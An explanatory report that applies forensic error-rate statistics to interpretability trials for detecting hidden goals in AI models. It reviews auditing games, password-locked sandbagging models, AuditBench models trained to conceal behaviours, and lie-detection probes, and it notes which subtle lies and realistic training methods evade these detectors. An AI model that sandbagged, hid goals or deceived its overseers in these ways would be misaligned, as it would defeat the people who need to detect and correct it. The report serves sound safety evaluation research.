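PCAST recalculated the first figure as 6 of 3,628, or 0.17%, by leaving out 455 comparisons in which the examiner reached no conclusion. It then gave an upper 95% confidence bound of 0.33%, or 1 in 306. If the true rate were higher than that, a study of this size would find six or fewer errors less than 5% of the time. PCAST wants juries to hear the bound because the main danger is underestimating how often examiners are wrong.

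PCAST found only one properly designed study of firearms comparison and concluded that the method would fall short of foundational validity until another group ran a second. The FBI (2016) objected that PCAST had made up its own criteria and never said how many studies would be enough. Researchers at the FBI's laboratory later had 173 examiners make 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases, using guns and steel ammunition chosen to make comparison hard (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*). The false positive rate was 0.66% for bullets (95% confidence interval 0.31% to 1.42%) and 0.93% for cartridge cases (0.55% to 1.57%).

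Earlier firearms studies had produced much lower error rates because of a flaw in their design. Examiners matched bullets to a set of guns that always included the right one, so they could get a perfect score by choosing the closest. In the four studies of this type that PCAST analysed, examiners made 2 false identifications in more than 10,000 answers. When the right gun might be missing, the false positive rate was roughly 100 times higher. An interpretability trial has the same flaw if every model in it has a planted behaviour, or if investigators choose the planted goal from a list. Investigators who know there is something to find will keep looking until they have an answer, and the trial can't measure how often they would report a hidden goal in a model without one.

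The later studies have critics too. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues, 2024) examined the design and statistics of every study the team could find. According to *Towards cumulative forensic science*, a commentary by Chin, Growns and colleagues, the team found flaws that make it impossible to determine the method's validity from these studies. One general weakness is that most participants are volunteers, and better examiners are more likely to take part. A developer who picks the test models for its own tool can unintentionally bias the result in much the same way.

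### What a trial on 54 models can show

The probe flagged 18 of the 24 planted-behaviour models, a sensitivity of 75% (95% confidence interval about 53% to 90%). A probe with a true sensitivity of 53% would flag 18 or more of the 24 only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 90% would flag 18 or fewer about as rarely. The probe also flagged 3 of the 30 ordinary models, a false positive rate of 10% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 27%).

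With the 5% prior, the probability of a hidden goal after a flag is about 70% at the favourable ends of both intervals and about 9% at the unfavourable ends. After a clean result, it is between about 0.5% and 3%. These ranges are somewhat too wide, because both rates are unlikely to lie at the same extreme. If the company will deploy only when the probability is below 1%, it cannot tell from the trial whether a clean result is good enough. Any doubt about whether planted goals resemble real ones would add to this uncertainty, which comes from chance alone.

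A test with no errors still leaves uncertainty about the true error rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper 95% bound of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 trials without an error, the true rate could be as high as 3%. For 25 trials without an error, PCAST gives the exact bound as about 1 in 9 (11%), while the rule gives 12%.

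If the probe had flagged none of the 30 ordinary models, its false positive rate could still have been about 10%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the developer would need to test around 300 ordinary models without a single flag. A deployment limit of 0.1% requires a sensitivity of just over 98%. To show that, the developer would need the probe to detect the planted behaviour in all of about 175 models that have it.

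All these figures assume that the results are independent, but often they aren't. In the firearms study that PCAST accepted, 5 of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications. Monson and colleagues also found that error rates differed between examiners, so instead of the usual interval, which assumes that everyone has the same rate, they used a model that gives each examiner their own rate. *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) points out that it isn't clear whether researchers should count examiners or test cases as the units.

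Interpretability trials have this problem when many of the test models come from the same few base models. Suppose the developer made its 24 planted-behaviour models from four base models, six from each. If the probe works well on one base model, it will probably catch most of the six models made from it. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number in each group and *r* is the correlation between results in the same group. With a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3.5, and the 24 models provide about as much information as 7 independent ones. The interval for 5 detections out of 7 runs from 29% to 96%.

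### Trials on parts with known flaws

In non-destructive testing, engineers use ultrasound, X-rays and electrical probes to look for cracks without cutting a part open. To test an inspector and an instrument together, they prepare parts with cracks of known sizes, mix in parts with no cracks, and record what the inspector reports.

An inspector's chance of finding a crack depends on its size, so engineers fit a curve that gives the probability of detection at each size. The probability is usually close to zero for tiny cracks and close to one for large ones. From the curve and its confidence bound, engineers find the size at which they can be 95% confident that the inspector detects at least 90% of cracks. They then assume that a crack of that size may have gone unnoticed, and schedule the next inspection before it could grow to a dangerous length.

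A simpler version of the test uses cracks of a single size, and the inspector has to find 29 out of 29. If the true detection rate were only 90%, the chance of finding 29 in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. The chance of finding 28 in a row would be 5.2%, which is just over the 5% limit, so 28 are not enough. An inspector who misses one crack has to find 45 out of 46. Good inspectors will often fail the test, since one who finds 95% of cracks has only a 23% chance of finding 29 in a row.

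By this standard the developer's trial was too small. Even if the probe had flagged all 24 models with planted behaviours, the developer could not have claimed a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, because a probe that detects 90% of such models would flag all 24 about 8% of the time (0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08).

The curve is at least as useful to a safety case as the pass mark. Suppose that, of the 24 planted goals, the probe flagged all 8 that were easy to detect, 6 of the 8 that were moderately hard and 4 of the 8 that were hard. The overall sensitivity is still 75%, but the developer could have raised it by planting more easy goals or lowered it by planting more hard ones. For a model that hides its goal well, the more relevant figure is the 4 out of 8, with an interval of roughly 16% to 84%.

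Engineers have an advantage because they can measure a crack directly. Researchers can make a planted goal harder to detect by training it in with fewer examples, mixing those examples into ordinary data, or training the model to conceal it. None of this shows how hard it would be to detect a goal that arose by accident. But if sensitivity drops steeply as planted goals get harder to detect, a reviewer should be reluctant to assume that the average sensitivity applies to one that arose by accident.

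### What to do with unclear results

So far the probe has always given a flag or a clean result. In practice some readings will be unclear, for example because the score falls close to the threshold. Suppose that 10 of the 27 clean results on ordinary models were actually unclear. The false positive rate then depends on how the developer counts those 10. The effect can be large. In the bullet comparisons in the study by Monson and colleagues, examiners gave an inconclusive answer for 1,861 of 2,842 non-matching sets.

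| Unclear results | Running example | Bullets, Monson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Count as correct | 3 of 30, 10% | 20 of 2,842, 0.7% |
| Left out | 3 of 20, 15% | 20 of 981, 2.0% |
| Count as errors | 13 of 30, 43% | 1,881 of 2,842, 66% |

Forensic scientists have argued for years about whether error rates should include inconclusive answers. PCAST leaves them out, because the evidence that convicts a defendant nearly always comes from an examiner who reached a conclusion. It gives the example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests, where a 1% error rate would be misleading because every conclusion was wrong. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, made the same objection to a study of handwriting examiners, whose false positive rate rises from 3.1% to 3.6% when inconclusive answers are left out. In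 *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), who ran the study, answered that they had counted inconclusive answers neither as errors nor as correct, and had also reported the rate Kukucka preferred.

Others think an inconclusive answer can be a mistake. Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich proposed in 2020 that it should count as one if the evidence was good enough for a conclusion, and that a panel of experts could decide whether it was. Monson and colleagues reply that an examiner who admits to being unsure has not said anything false, and that panels are fallible. They cite a palm-print study with 45 cases in which an examiner declared a match but the consensus was that there was none, and the consensus was wrong in 36.

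Swofford and colleagues agree that an inconclusive answer is neither right nor wrong, but they show that this makes error rates alone a poor guide to a method. A method that always answers "inconclusive" has an error rate of zero and is useless. They recommend publishing the whole table, with the share of each possible answer for matching and for non-matching samples. Such a table can show that an inconclusive answer is itself evidence. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023), 228 firearms examiners answered "inconclusive" for 36% of cartridge cases from different guns and only 6% of those from the same gun. Rosenblum, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Misuse of statistical method results in highly biased interpretation of forensic evidence*, criticise the statistical method behind that study's conclusions, but these two percentages come from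 simple counts and don't depend on that method.

Reporting the full table seems best for interpretability too. Suppose the probe gave no unclear readings on the 24 planted-behaviour models. A flag still raises the probability of a hidden goal to 28%, because the probe still flags 75% of the planted-behaviour models and 10% of the ordinary ones. But only 17 of the 30 ordinary models now have a clean result, so a clean result lowers the probability to 2.3% instead of 1.4%. The developer had recorded unclear readings as clean, which made a clean result look like stronger evidence against a hidden goal than it was.

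A reviewer who needs a single pair of error rates should classify unclear readings by what the developer does after them. If the developer stops and investigates, an unclear reading counts as a flag, and the false positive rate is 43%. If the developer deploys, it counts as a clean result, and an unclear reading on a model with a planted behaviour is a miss.

A probe also produces a score, which the developer can publish. *How to make better forensic decisions* argues that letting examiners answer "inconclusive" damages validation data, because they don't decide any case that falls between two cut-offs, and nobody learns how they would have done on the difficult ones. With the probe's scores, a reviewer can calculate the error rates at any threshold.

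### A specification for an interpretability trial

A developer who wants to quote error rates in a safety case should run a trial that meets these conditions:

1. People with no stake in the result choose the models. Whoever operates the tool doesn't know which models have a planted behaviour, or how many do, and has no contact with anyone who knows.
2. The trial includes ordinary models, at least as many as planted ones. Some of them have had harmless fine-tuning of the same kind and amount, because otherwise a tool could score well by detecting fine-tuning instead of hidden goals. (Their freedom from hidden goals is still an assumption.)
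3. Before the first run, the developer writes down the version of the tool, the threshold, the rule for unclear readings and the number of models. If it changes any of them later, it starts again with new models.
4. The planted behaviours range from easy to hard and come from several base models, including the closest available relatives of the model that the company wants to deploy. The developer reports sensitivity separately for each level of difficulty. To claim 90% detection at any level, it needs 29 independent detections out of 29, or 45 out of 46.
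5. The developer publishes the full table of flags, unclear readings and clean results, with the scores and with confidence intervals that allow for related models. Errors stay in the count even if somebody can explain them. In a fingerprint study by the Miami-Dade police, 35 of 42 false matches looked like clerical slips, and leaving them out would have cut the false positive rate from 4.2% to 0.7%. PCAST did not accept that.
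6. The developer also reports trials that it abandoned or repeated. A tool that detects only 90% of hidden goals has a 4.7% chance of passing the 29-model test once, but a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

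## What tests on models with planted behaviours have found

No published trial seems to meet all six of these conditions. In most trials, researchers give an auditor a model with a planted behaviour and count how often the auditor identifies it. The results are still the best available evidence on how well interpretability tools work, and they vary widely with how the researchers planted the behaviour.

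### The auditing games

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The model exploited flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and the researchers also trained it to conceal this. The teams had 52 such flaws to uncover, and *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that not every team succeeded even after tens of researcher-hours.

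Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found its hidden objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and didn't find it. Inspecting sparse autoencoder features was one of the methods that worked, but the successful teams could also search the training data, so the game doesn't show how much interpretability contributed to their success. The game also couldn't test for false alarms, because its only model did have a hidden objective.

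Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, added models without the behaviour being tested for, which was sandbagging (hiding a capability during a test). A red team fine-tuned five models, two of which performed badly on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. It gave two of the three non-sandbagging models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to try to cause false alarms. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to decide which models were sandbagging.

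The blue team classified one model out of five correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three innocent models, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. Linear probes for deception would have led to somewhat better answers. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many tasks, but they also gave false alarms on the double negatives. The blue team had no good way to decide how much to trust the probes, and did not trust them enough to rely on them.

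In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance, which exposed Cedar. But the same training sometimes improved innocent models too. The team also became less suspicious of the other sandbagger, which it had caught in the first phase, and finished by judging two of the five models correctly. These models may be harder to catch than ones that learn to sandbag by accident, because the red team built them to fool auditors. Taylor and colleagues do not estimate error rates because they had only ten models (including five from a practice game) and one blue team.

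### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can play the game thousands of times. Its 56 main models are all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, appear only in certain settings.

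The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways. For the transcript-trained models, they used 3,000 conversations in which the assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. For the document-trained models, they wrote 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had displayed the behaviour. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used only example answers that did not confess. KTO also used confessions as examples of what to avoid, and produced models that confessed less.

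The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools. With the default set, the auditor could only chat with the target and write the target's standing instructions. Each of the other sets added one tool.

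| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None (default) | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, not its internals. In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent chooses the first words of the target's answer. "Scaffolded" means a second AI model writes many varied prompts for the technique and the agent sees all the results. Without scaffolding, these techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

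The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into words. On document-trained models with SFT against confession, the tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On transcript-trained models with SFT, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with KTO, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for transcript-trained ones.

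These averages include some large gains. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which the model expressed only when discussing specific legislation. On the easiest version of this model, the default agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with scaffolded prefilling, and also in 15 with scaffolded text completion. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it, but with scaffolded user sampling the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with SFT.

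The white-box tools therefore helped on the models that were already easiest to audit. A reviewer worried about a model that hides its goal well should give more weight to the KTO results, where the tools did not help on average.

Some of the failures may reflect weaknesses in the test models more than in the tools. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 AuditBench models on prompts that should bring out their planted behaviour. Only seven showed it in more than half of their answers and at a rate at least 20 percentage points above an ordinary model's. An auditor can hardly be blamed for missing a behaviour that seldom appears, though a real hidden goal might also seldom appear.

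### Why good evidence did not always help the agent

In AuditBench, a tool could produce the right evidence without making the agent more successful, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The gap exists partly because agents didn't always use the tools they had. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it.

Some tools also drew the agent away from questions that would have worked. Under honesty steering, the target models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time following up these confessions. On the easiest models, the agent scored 11 percentage points lower than it did with no tool. In other runs, the agent had the evidence but could not interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for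 the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

This is another reason to test a tool together with whoever will read its output. The gap may shrink, though, because Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025, and a stronger agent might make better use of the same tools.

### What a success rate leaves out

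AuditBench measures how much a tool helps an auditor who has been told that something is hidden. It does not give the developer in the running example the tool's sensitivity or false positive rate.

AuditBench has the same flaw as the early firearms studies, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. An agent given an ordinary model and the same instructions would still have to make ten guesses. If each guess counted as a flag, the false positive rate would be 100%. A developer could add a step to check the guesses, but would then have to measure that step's error rates as well.

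AuditBench's success rate is not the sensitivity either. It could be too low, because an agent fails if it notices something wrong with a model but can't say what, though its suspicion might be enough to stop a deployment. It could also be too high, because an auditor who doesn't know whether there is anything to find may give up sooner than one who does.

The sandbagging games did include innocent models, and the auditors flagged all three in the first phase. Three models are too few for a useful estimate of the false-positive rate (the 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 100%). But the result is a warning that auditors who are good at finding planted behaviours could also be prone to reporting behaviours that aren't there.

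### Probes for lies and deception

Studies of probes come closer to what a safety case needs, because they usually include honest examples and report false positive rates. However, they calculate these rates over pieces of text, not over models. A probe with 90% sensitivity flags 90% of lies, but not necessarily 90% of models that have a hidden goal.

Researchers usually summarise a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In an early study from 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on simple examples of honesty and dishonesty, and reported AUROCs of 0.96 or more on realistic scenarios such as insider trading.

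A probe can have a high overall AUROC and still miss most lies of a particular kind. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested a probe on two Llama models and got AUROCs of 0.94 for the smaller and 0.98 for the larger. Most of the lies in this test came from models instructed to deceive. When the researchers compared only uninstructed lies with truthful answers to the same questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.53 and 0.72, depending on the model and the probe's training data. At its normal threshold, the probe flagged 9% of the smaller model's uninstructed lies and 2% of the larger model's.

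The overall score had looked so good because there were few of these lies. They made up 122 of the larger model's 2,928 deceptive answers, so a probe could miss every one and still catch 96% of the total. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take the probe's poor performance on these lies as strong evidence that it is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle. They misled by omission or euphemism, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. This is a fair point, and labelling such answers is also a problem, but a model that wanted to mislead its developers would have good reason to choose subtle lies.

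False alarm rates also vary between settings. The same researchers trained a probe for the smaller model on one dataset of lies. When they set it to catch 99% of the lies in another dataset, it also flagged about half of the honest answers.

Even a probe with an excellent AUROC may catch few lies once its threshold is high enough to keep false alarms rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents working under pressure, a probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive sessions at a 2% false positive rate, but only 18.9% at a 1% rate. These false positive rates are per turn, and a session has many turns. At 1% per turn, an honest 20-turn session would trigger at least one false alarm about 18% of the time, if the turns were independent.

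A probe may also have learned something other than deception. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that only false statements follow its instructions. Many lie detectors failed this test, which suggests that they were responding partly to whether the model did what the user expected. A model can also deceive without saying anything false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which re-examined eight published probes, points out that developers often present a probe as a deception detector when they have in effect trained it to detect lies.

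According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), detectors that work on one type of lie often fail on another, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. Safety cases would most need probes for those lies. One response is to build a separate probe for each type. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes on ten deception datasets and, for one comparison, reported the result of the best probe on each. This suggests what a well-chosen probe could achieve, but a developer with a new model would have to choose a probe before knowing which works best.

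Training on more varied data seems to help. In the work on the truthfulness spectrum, a probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 examples to detect sabotage by AI agents. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than either a separate AI monitor or the agent's own reports. The probes were much weaker on the smallest models. These results are the most encouraging so far, and they make a good case for using probes as alarms, but a weaker one for claiming that a model has no hidden goal.

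### Traces left by fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces in a model's activations that reveal a planted behaviour. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on random web text before and after fine-tuning and took the difference in activations over the first few tokens. The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers added the difference to its activations and asked for a joke, it started writing a cake recipe.

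An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. The best agent without them did so for 39%, even though it could ask the models ten times as many questions. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can do slightly better by representing cakes all the time. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, but in some models it also weakened the planted belief.

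In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method used to plant a behaviour affects how easily tools find it. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often, so any remaining differences in how easily a tool found it should come mostly from the training method. These differences were large, and no method was consistently the easiest or hardest across quirks, tools and base models. Minder and colleagues' remedy of mixing in unrelated data was unreliable. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

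Quirks were generally harder to find when the training was more realistic. Activation oracles usually did badly on models trained with the quirk mixed into data from the base model's original training. They also did badly on fresh models that had learned the quirk from the answers of a model that already had it, averaging 16.3% accuracy, compared with 41.1% on directly trained models. If the sensitivity of the running example's probe fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 75% to about 30%, and a clean result would be very weak evidence that the new model has no hidden goal. The proportion comes from a different tool on very small models with harmless quirks, so this is only an illustration of how much could depend on the training method, which many trials barely report.

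Models with planted behaviours can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that planting a behaviour often damages the rest of the model. They took 80 published models with hidden rules for deciding questions such as whether to buy a car, and planted the same rules again by a gentler method. The new versions held better conversations and reasoned more naturally. The logit lens improved most at finding the rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. It also worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, among 19 of those from Szablewski and colleagues.

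Wang and colleagues found a less consistent pattern when they audited 163 new models with planted medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. For the racial bias, a white-box readout revealed more in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but for a gender bias, it revealed less in models that had kept more of their ability to chat. All of these findings are correlations. Wang and colleagues also found that mixing in ordinary chat data made the models' reasoning look less natural. They advise against it unless there is another reason to do it, so the advice on how to build a realistic test model now conflicts.

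Until somebody settles this, a developer should plant each behaviour by several methods, including second-hand training, and check that the models display it equally often and can still hold a normal conversation. The safety case should report the probe's sensitivity for each method as well as each level of difficulty.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

The most direct way to test whether these results carry over is to try the tools on behaviour that arose naturally, but nobody knows the true cause of such behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got around this by running experiments on the prompt. An AI investigator looked for surprising answers to real users' questions, changed one thing in the prompt at a time, and measured how often the surprising answer came back.

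In one case, Google's Gemma model misread a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

The researchers then showed another AI model the original conversation and a proposed change, and asked whether the change would affect the behaviour. Sometimes this model could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. None of the three improved its predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, even after the researchers had tried hard to get better results with the tools. The test wasn't run by a sceptic, since Karvonen was also the lead author of the work that introduced activation oracles.

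The researchers attribute this to planted quirks looking out of place. When a model is hiding the word "tree", the idea of a tree is active in conversations that never mention one, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. In the Gemma example, by contrast, the cause was in the prompt. The tools' output often included both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected the two. The descriptions in ordinary language stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour.

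Karvonen and colleagues also examined the use of interpretability for finding leads, looking at four published cases in which the language-describing tool had helped explain a model's odd behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

The experiment is limited as evidence about hidden goals because it covers only behaviour that a change to the prompt can switch on or off, and because its tools could read activations but not alter them, which rules out steering. A hidden goal might also be more like a planted quirk than like Gemma's mistake. If the goal were active during unrelated work, it would be a concept that didn't belong there, and the tools might find it. If it became active only when the model had an opportunity to pursue it, the concept might fit the conversation well enough that an auditor would overlook it. The developer in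 the running example has no evidence about which is more likely, because the hidden goals in its trial were all planted.

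## Estimate error rates when the true answer is unknown

A trial can count a tool's mistakes only if somebody knows which models have the trait. In the running example, the developer can't be sure of either label. Its ordinary models may have goals that nobody planted, and training may have produced the behaviour in the planted-behaviour models without giving them a goal. Medical statisticians have several methods for judging a test when nobody knows for certain who is ill.

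### Why deception is hard to label

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack the labelled examples needed to test such a detector. The paper focuses on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. To label an example as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, but a transcript is often consistent with several answers.

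Behaviour that looks deceptive may be only a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned just that whining opens the door. A poker player's bluff is different because it depends on what the opponent will believe. One way to distinguish the two is to change the audience. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it is probably acting from habit. Researchers can run similar experiments on a model by varying its prompt. But a model that they trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably acting more from reflex than from strategy, so a detector of strategic deception that doesn't flag it may not have made a mistake.

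The model may also be role-playing. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the President asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the scene was real. They asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to appear in real use, and all but one judged most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users.

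Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes, and then a false statement is an honest mistake. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its standing instructions that it was Qwen, another AI model. Gemini usually kept claiming to be Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing. The same request nearly always made it drop a MASK character, and also made it stop claiming to be Qwen when the instructions had said "Pretend you are Qwen". A probe that detects no lie when Gemini calls itself Qwen may therefore be right, even though the result would be scored as a miss if the labels were based on the facts.

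### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds. They think all of them are worth pursuing and that none is enough.

Researchers could look for known falsehoods, statements the model makes but believes to be false, whatever its intentions. Examples are easier to produce than examples of deception, and a model must be able to state known falsehoods in order to deceive. But researchers still have to establish what the model believes, so reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs remain a problem.

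They could take their labels from the model's written reasoning. A written plan to mislead someone leaves little doubt that the model is being deceptive. However, they would label any deception that the model doesn't write down as "honest", so the trial's results wouldn't show whether a detector picks up deception or only written plans. More capable models may also need to write down less of their reasoning.

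A third approach is to train a belief into a model and have it lie about that belief. But training directly shapes what a model does, and checking whether it also holds the belief is as hard as in any other model. Implausible beliefs in particular often fail to take hold. If the researchers also train the model never to admit the belief, they remove the easiest evidence that the model holds it.

Deception in real use involves actions, which reveal more about beliefs than conversation does, but it also has more possible explanations. In 2025 Smith and colleagues thought that models might not yet deceive strategically in such settings. *Telling FIBS* lists incidents from 2026 in which agents hacked companies and tried to mislead people, so there may now be more cases to study, but someone has to work out why the agents acted as they did in each one.

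A detector that works on simple cases might also work on strategic ones, but nobody can currently show that it does. A company will want that evidence before it pauses a deployment based on a detector's result.

### How often the labels may be wrong

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of planted-behaviour models, including AuditBench and the models from the sandbagging games, and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. The team behind the sandbagging games had itself written that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". In another family, researchers had trained a model to assume that the user was a woman and to deny knowing it. On new questions, the model still assumed a man 23% of the time.

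Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to reason openly about a hidden belief while denying it in their answers, and kept only conversations in which the reasoning showed the belief. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors that use activations or answer probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for, but their scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained models. An AI judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but keeping only those conversations had favoured it. Cooney and colleagues describe the problem as circular. To prove that a test model is lying, researchers already need some way to detect the lie, so their test set contains only lies that somebody can detect.

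The probes in *Telling FIBS* had far more training data and did much better on eight models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. For five of the eight, they separated false denials of a hidden goal from true ones with an AUROC of at least 0.90. The worst result was 0.63, for a model trained to do badly at maths. *Telling FIBS* argues that the label was at fault, because the model did not necessarily believe it had this goal when asked. Once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. This explanation may well be right, but part of the evidence for it came from activation oracles, whose own error rates are uncertain. A developer who blames the label for a miss like this needs evidence about the model's beliefs that doesn't depend on another unproven tool.

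Better experiments can establish the true answer in some cases. In ordinary honest examples, the true answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe could be tracking either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) separates the two by randomising the code in which the model must answer. Probes trained this way reached an AUROC of 1.000 in deceptive settings where probes trained only on honest examples scored near zero. This method works because the researchers chose the true answer, a secret bit, so it does not extend to goals that arise by accident. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) similarly distinguishes checking an output against the facts from showing strategic deception, which also requires evidence that the model was pursuing a goal.

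### What an imperfect reference does to the numbers

Medical researchers normally judge a new test against a reference standard, which may itself be wrong. Walter and Irwig warn against assuming that a senior clinician, for example, is always right. The resulting error can be surprisingly large. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, and the reference has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% (specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative).

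| | Reference positive | Reference negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Suppose a new test is perfect and flags exactly the 100 people who are ill. Researchers who trust the reference believe that 170 people are ill and see the new test flag only 80 of them, so they estimate its sensitivity at 47%. The estimate is this low mainly because the reference's 90 false positives outnumber the 80 real cases it found. An imperfect reference can also make a test look better than it is, since a new test that made exactly the same mistakes as the reference would appear to be perfect.

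If researchers know the reference's error rates from earlier studies, they can correct for them. If *D* of the 1,000 people are ill, the reference should flag 0.8 × *D* + 0.1 × (1,000 − *D*). It flagged 170, so *D* is 100. The new test flagged 100 people, and the reference flagged 80 of them. The same calculation for this group shows that all 100 are ill. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes three correction methods of this kind, all of which require the two tests to err independently.

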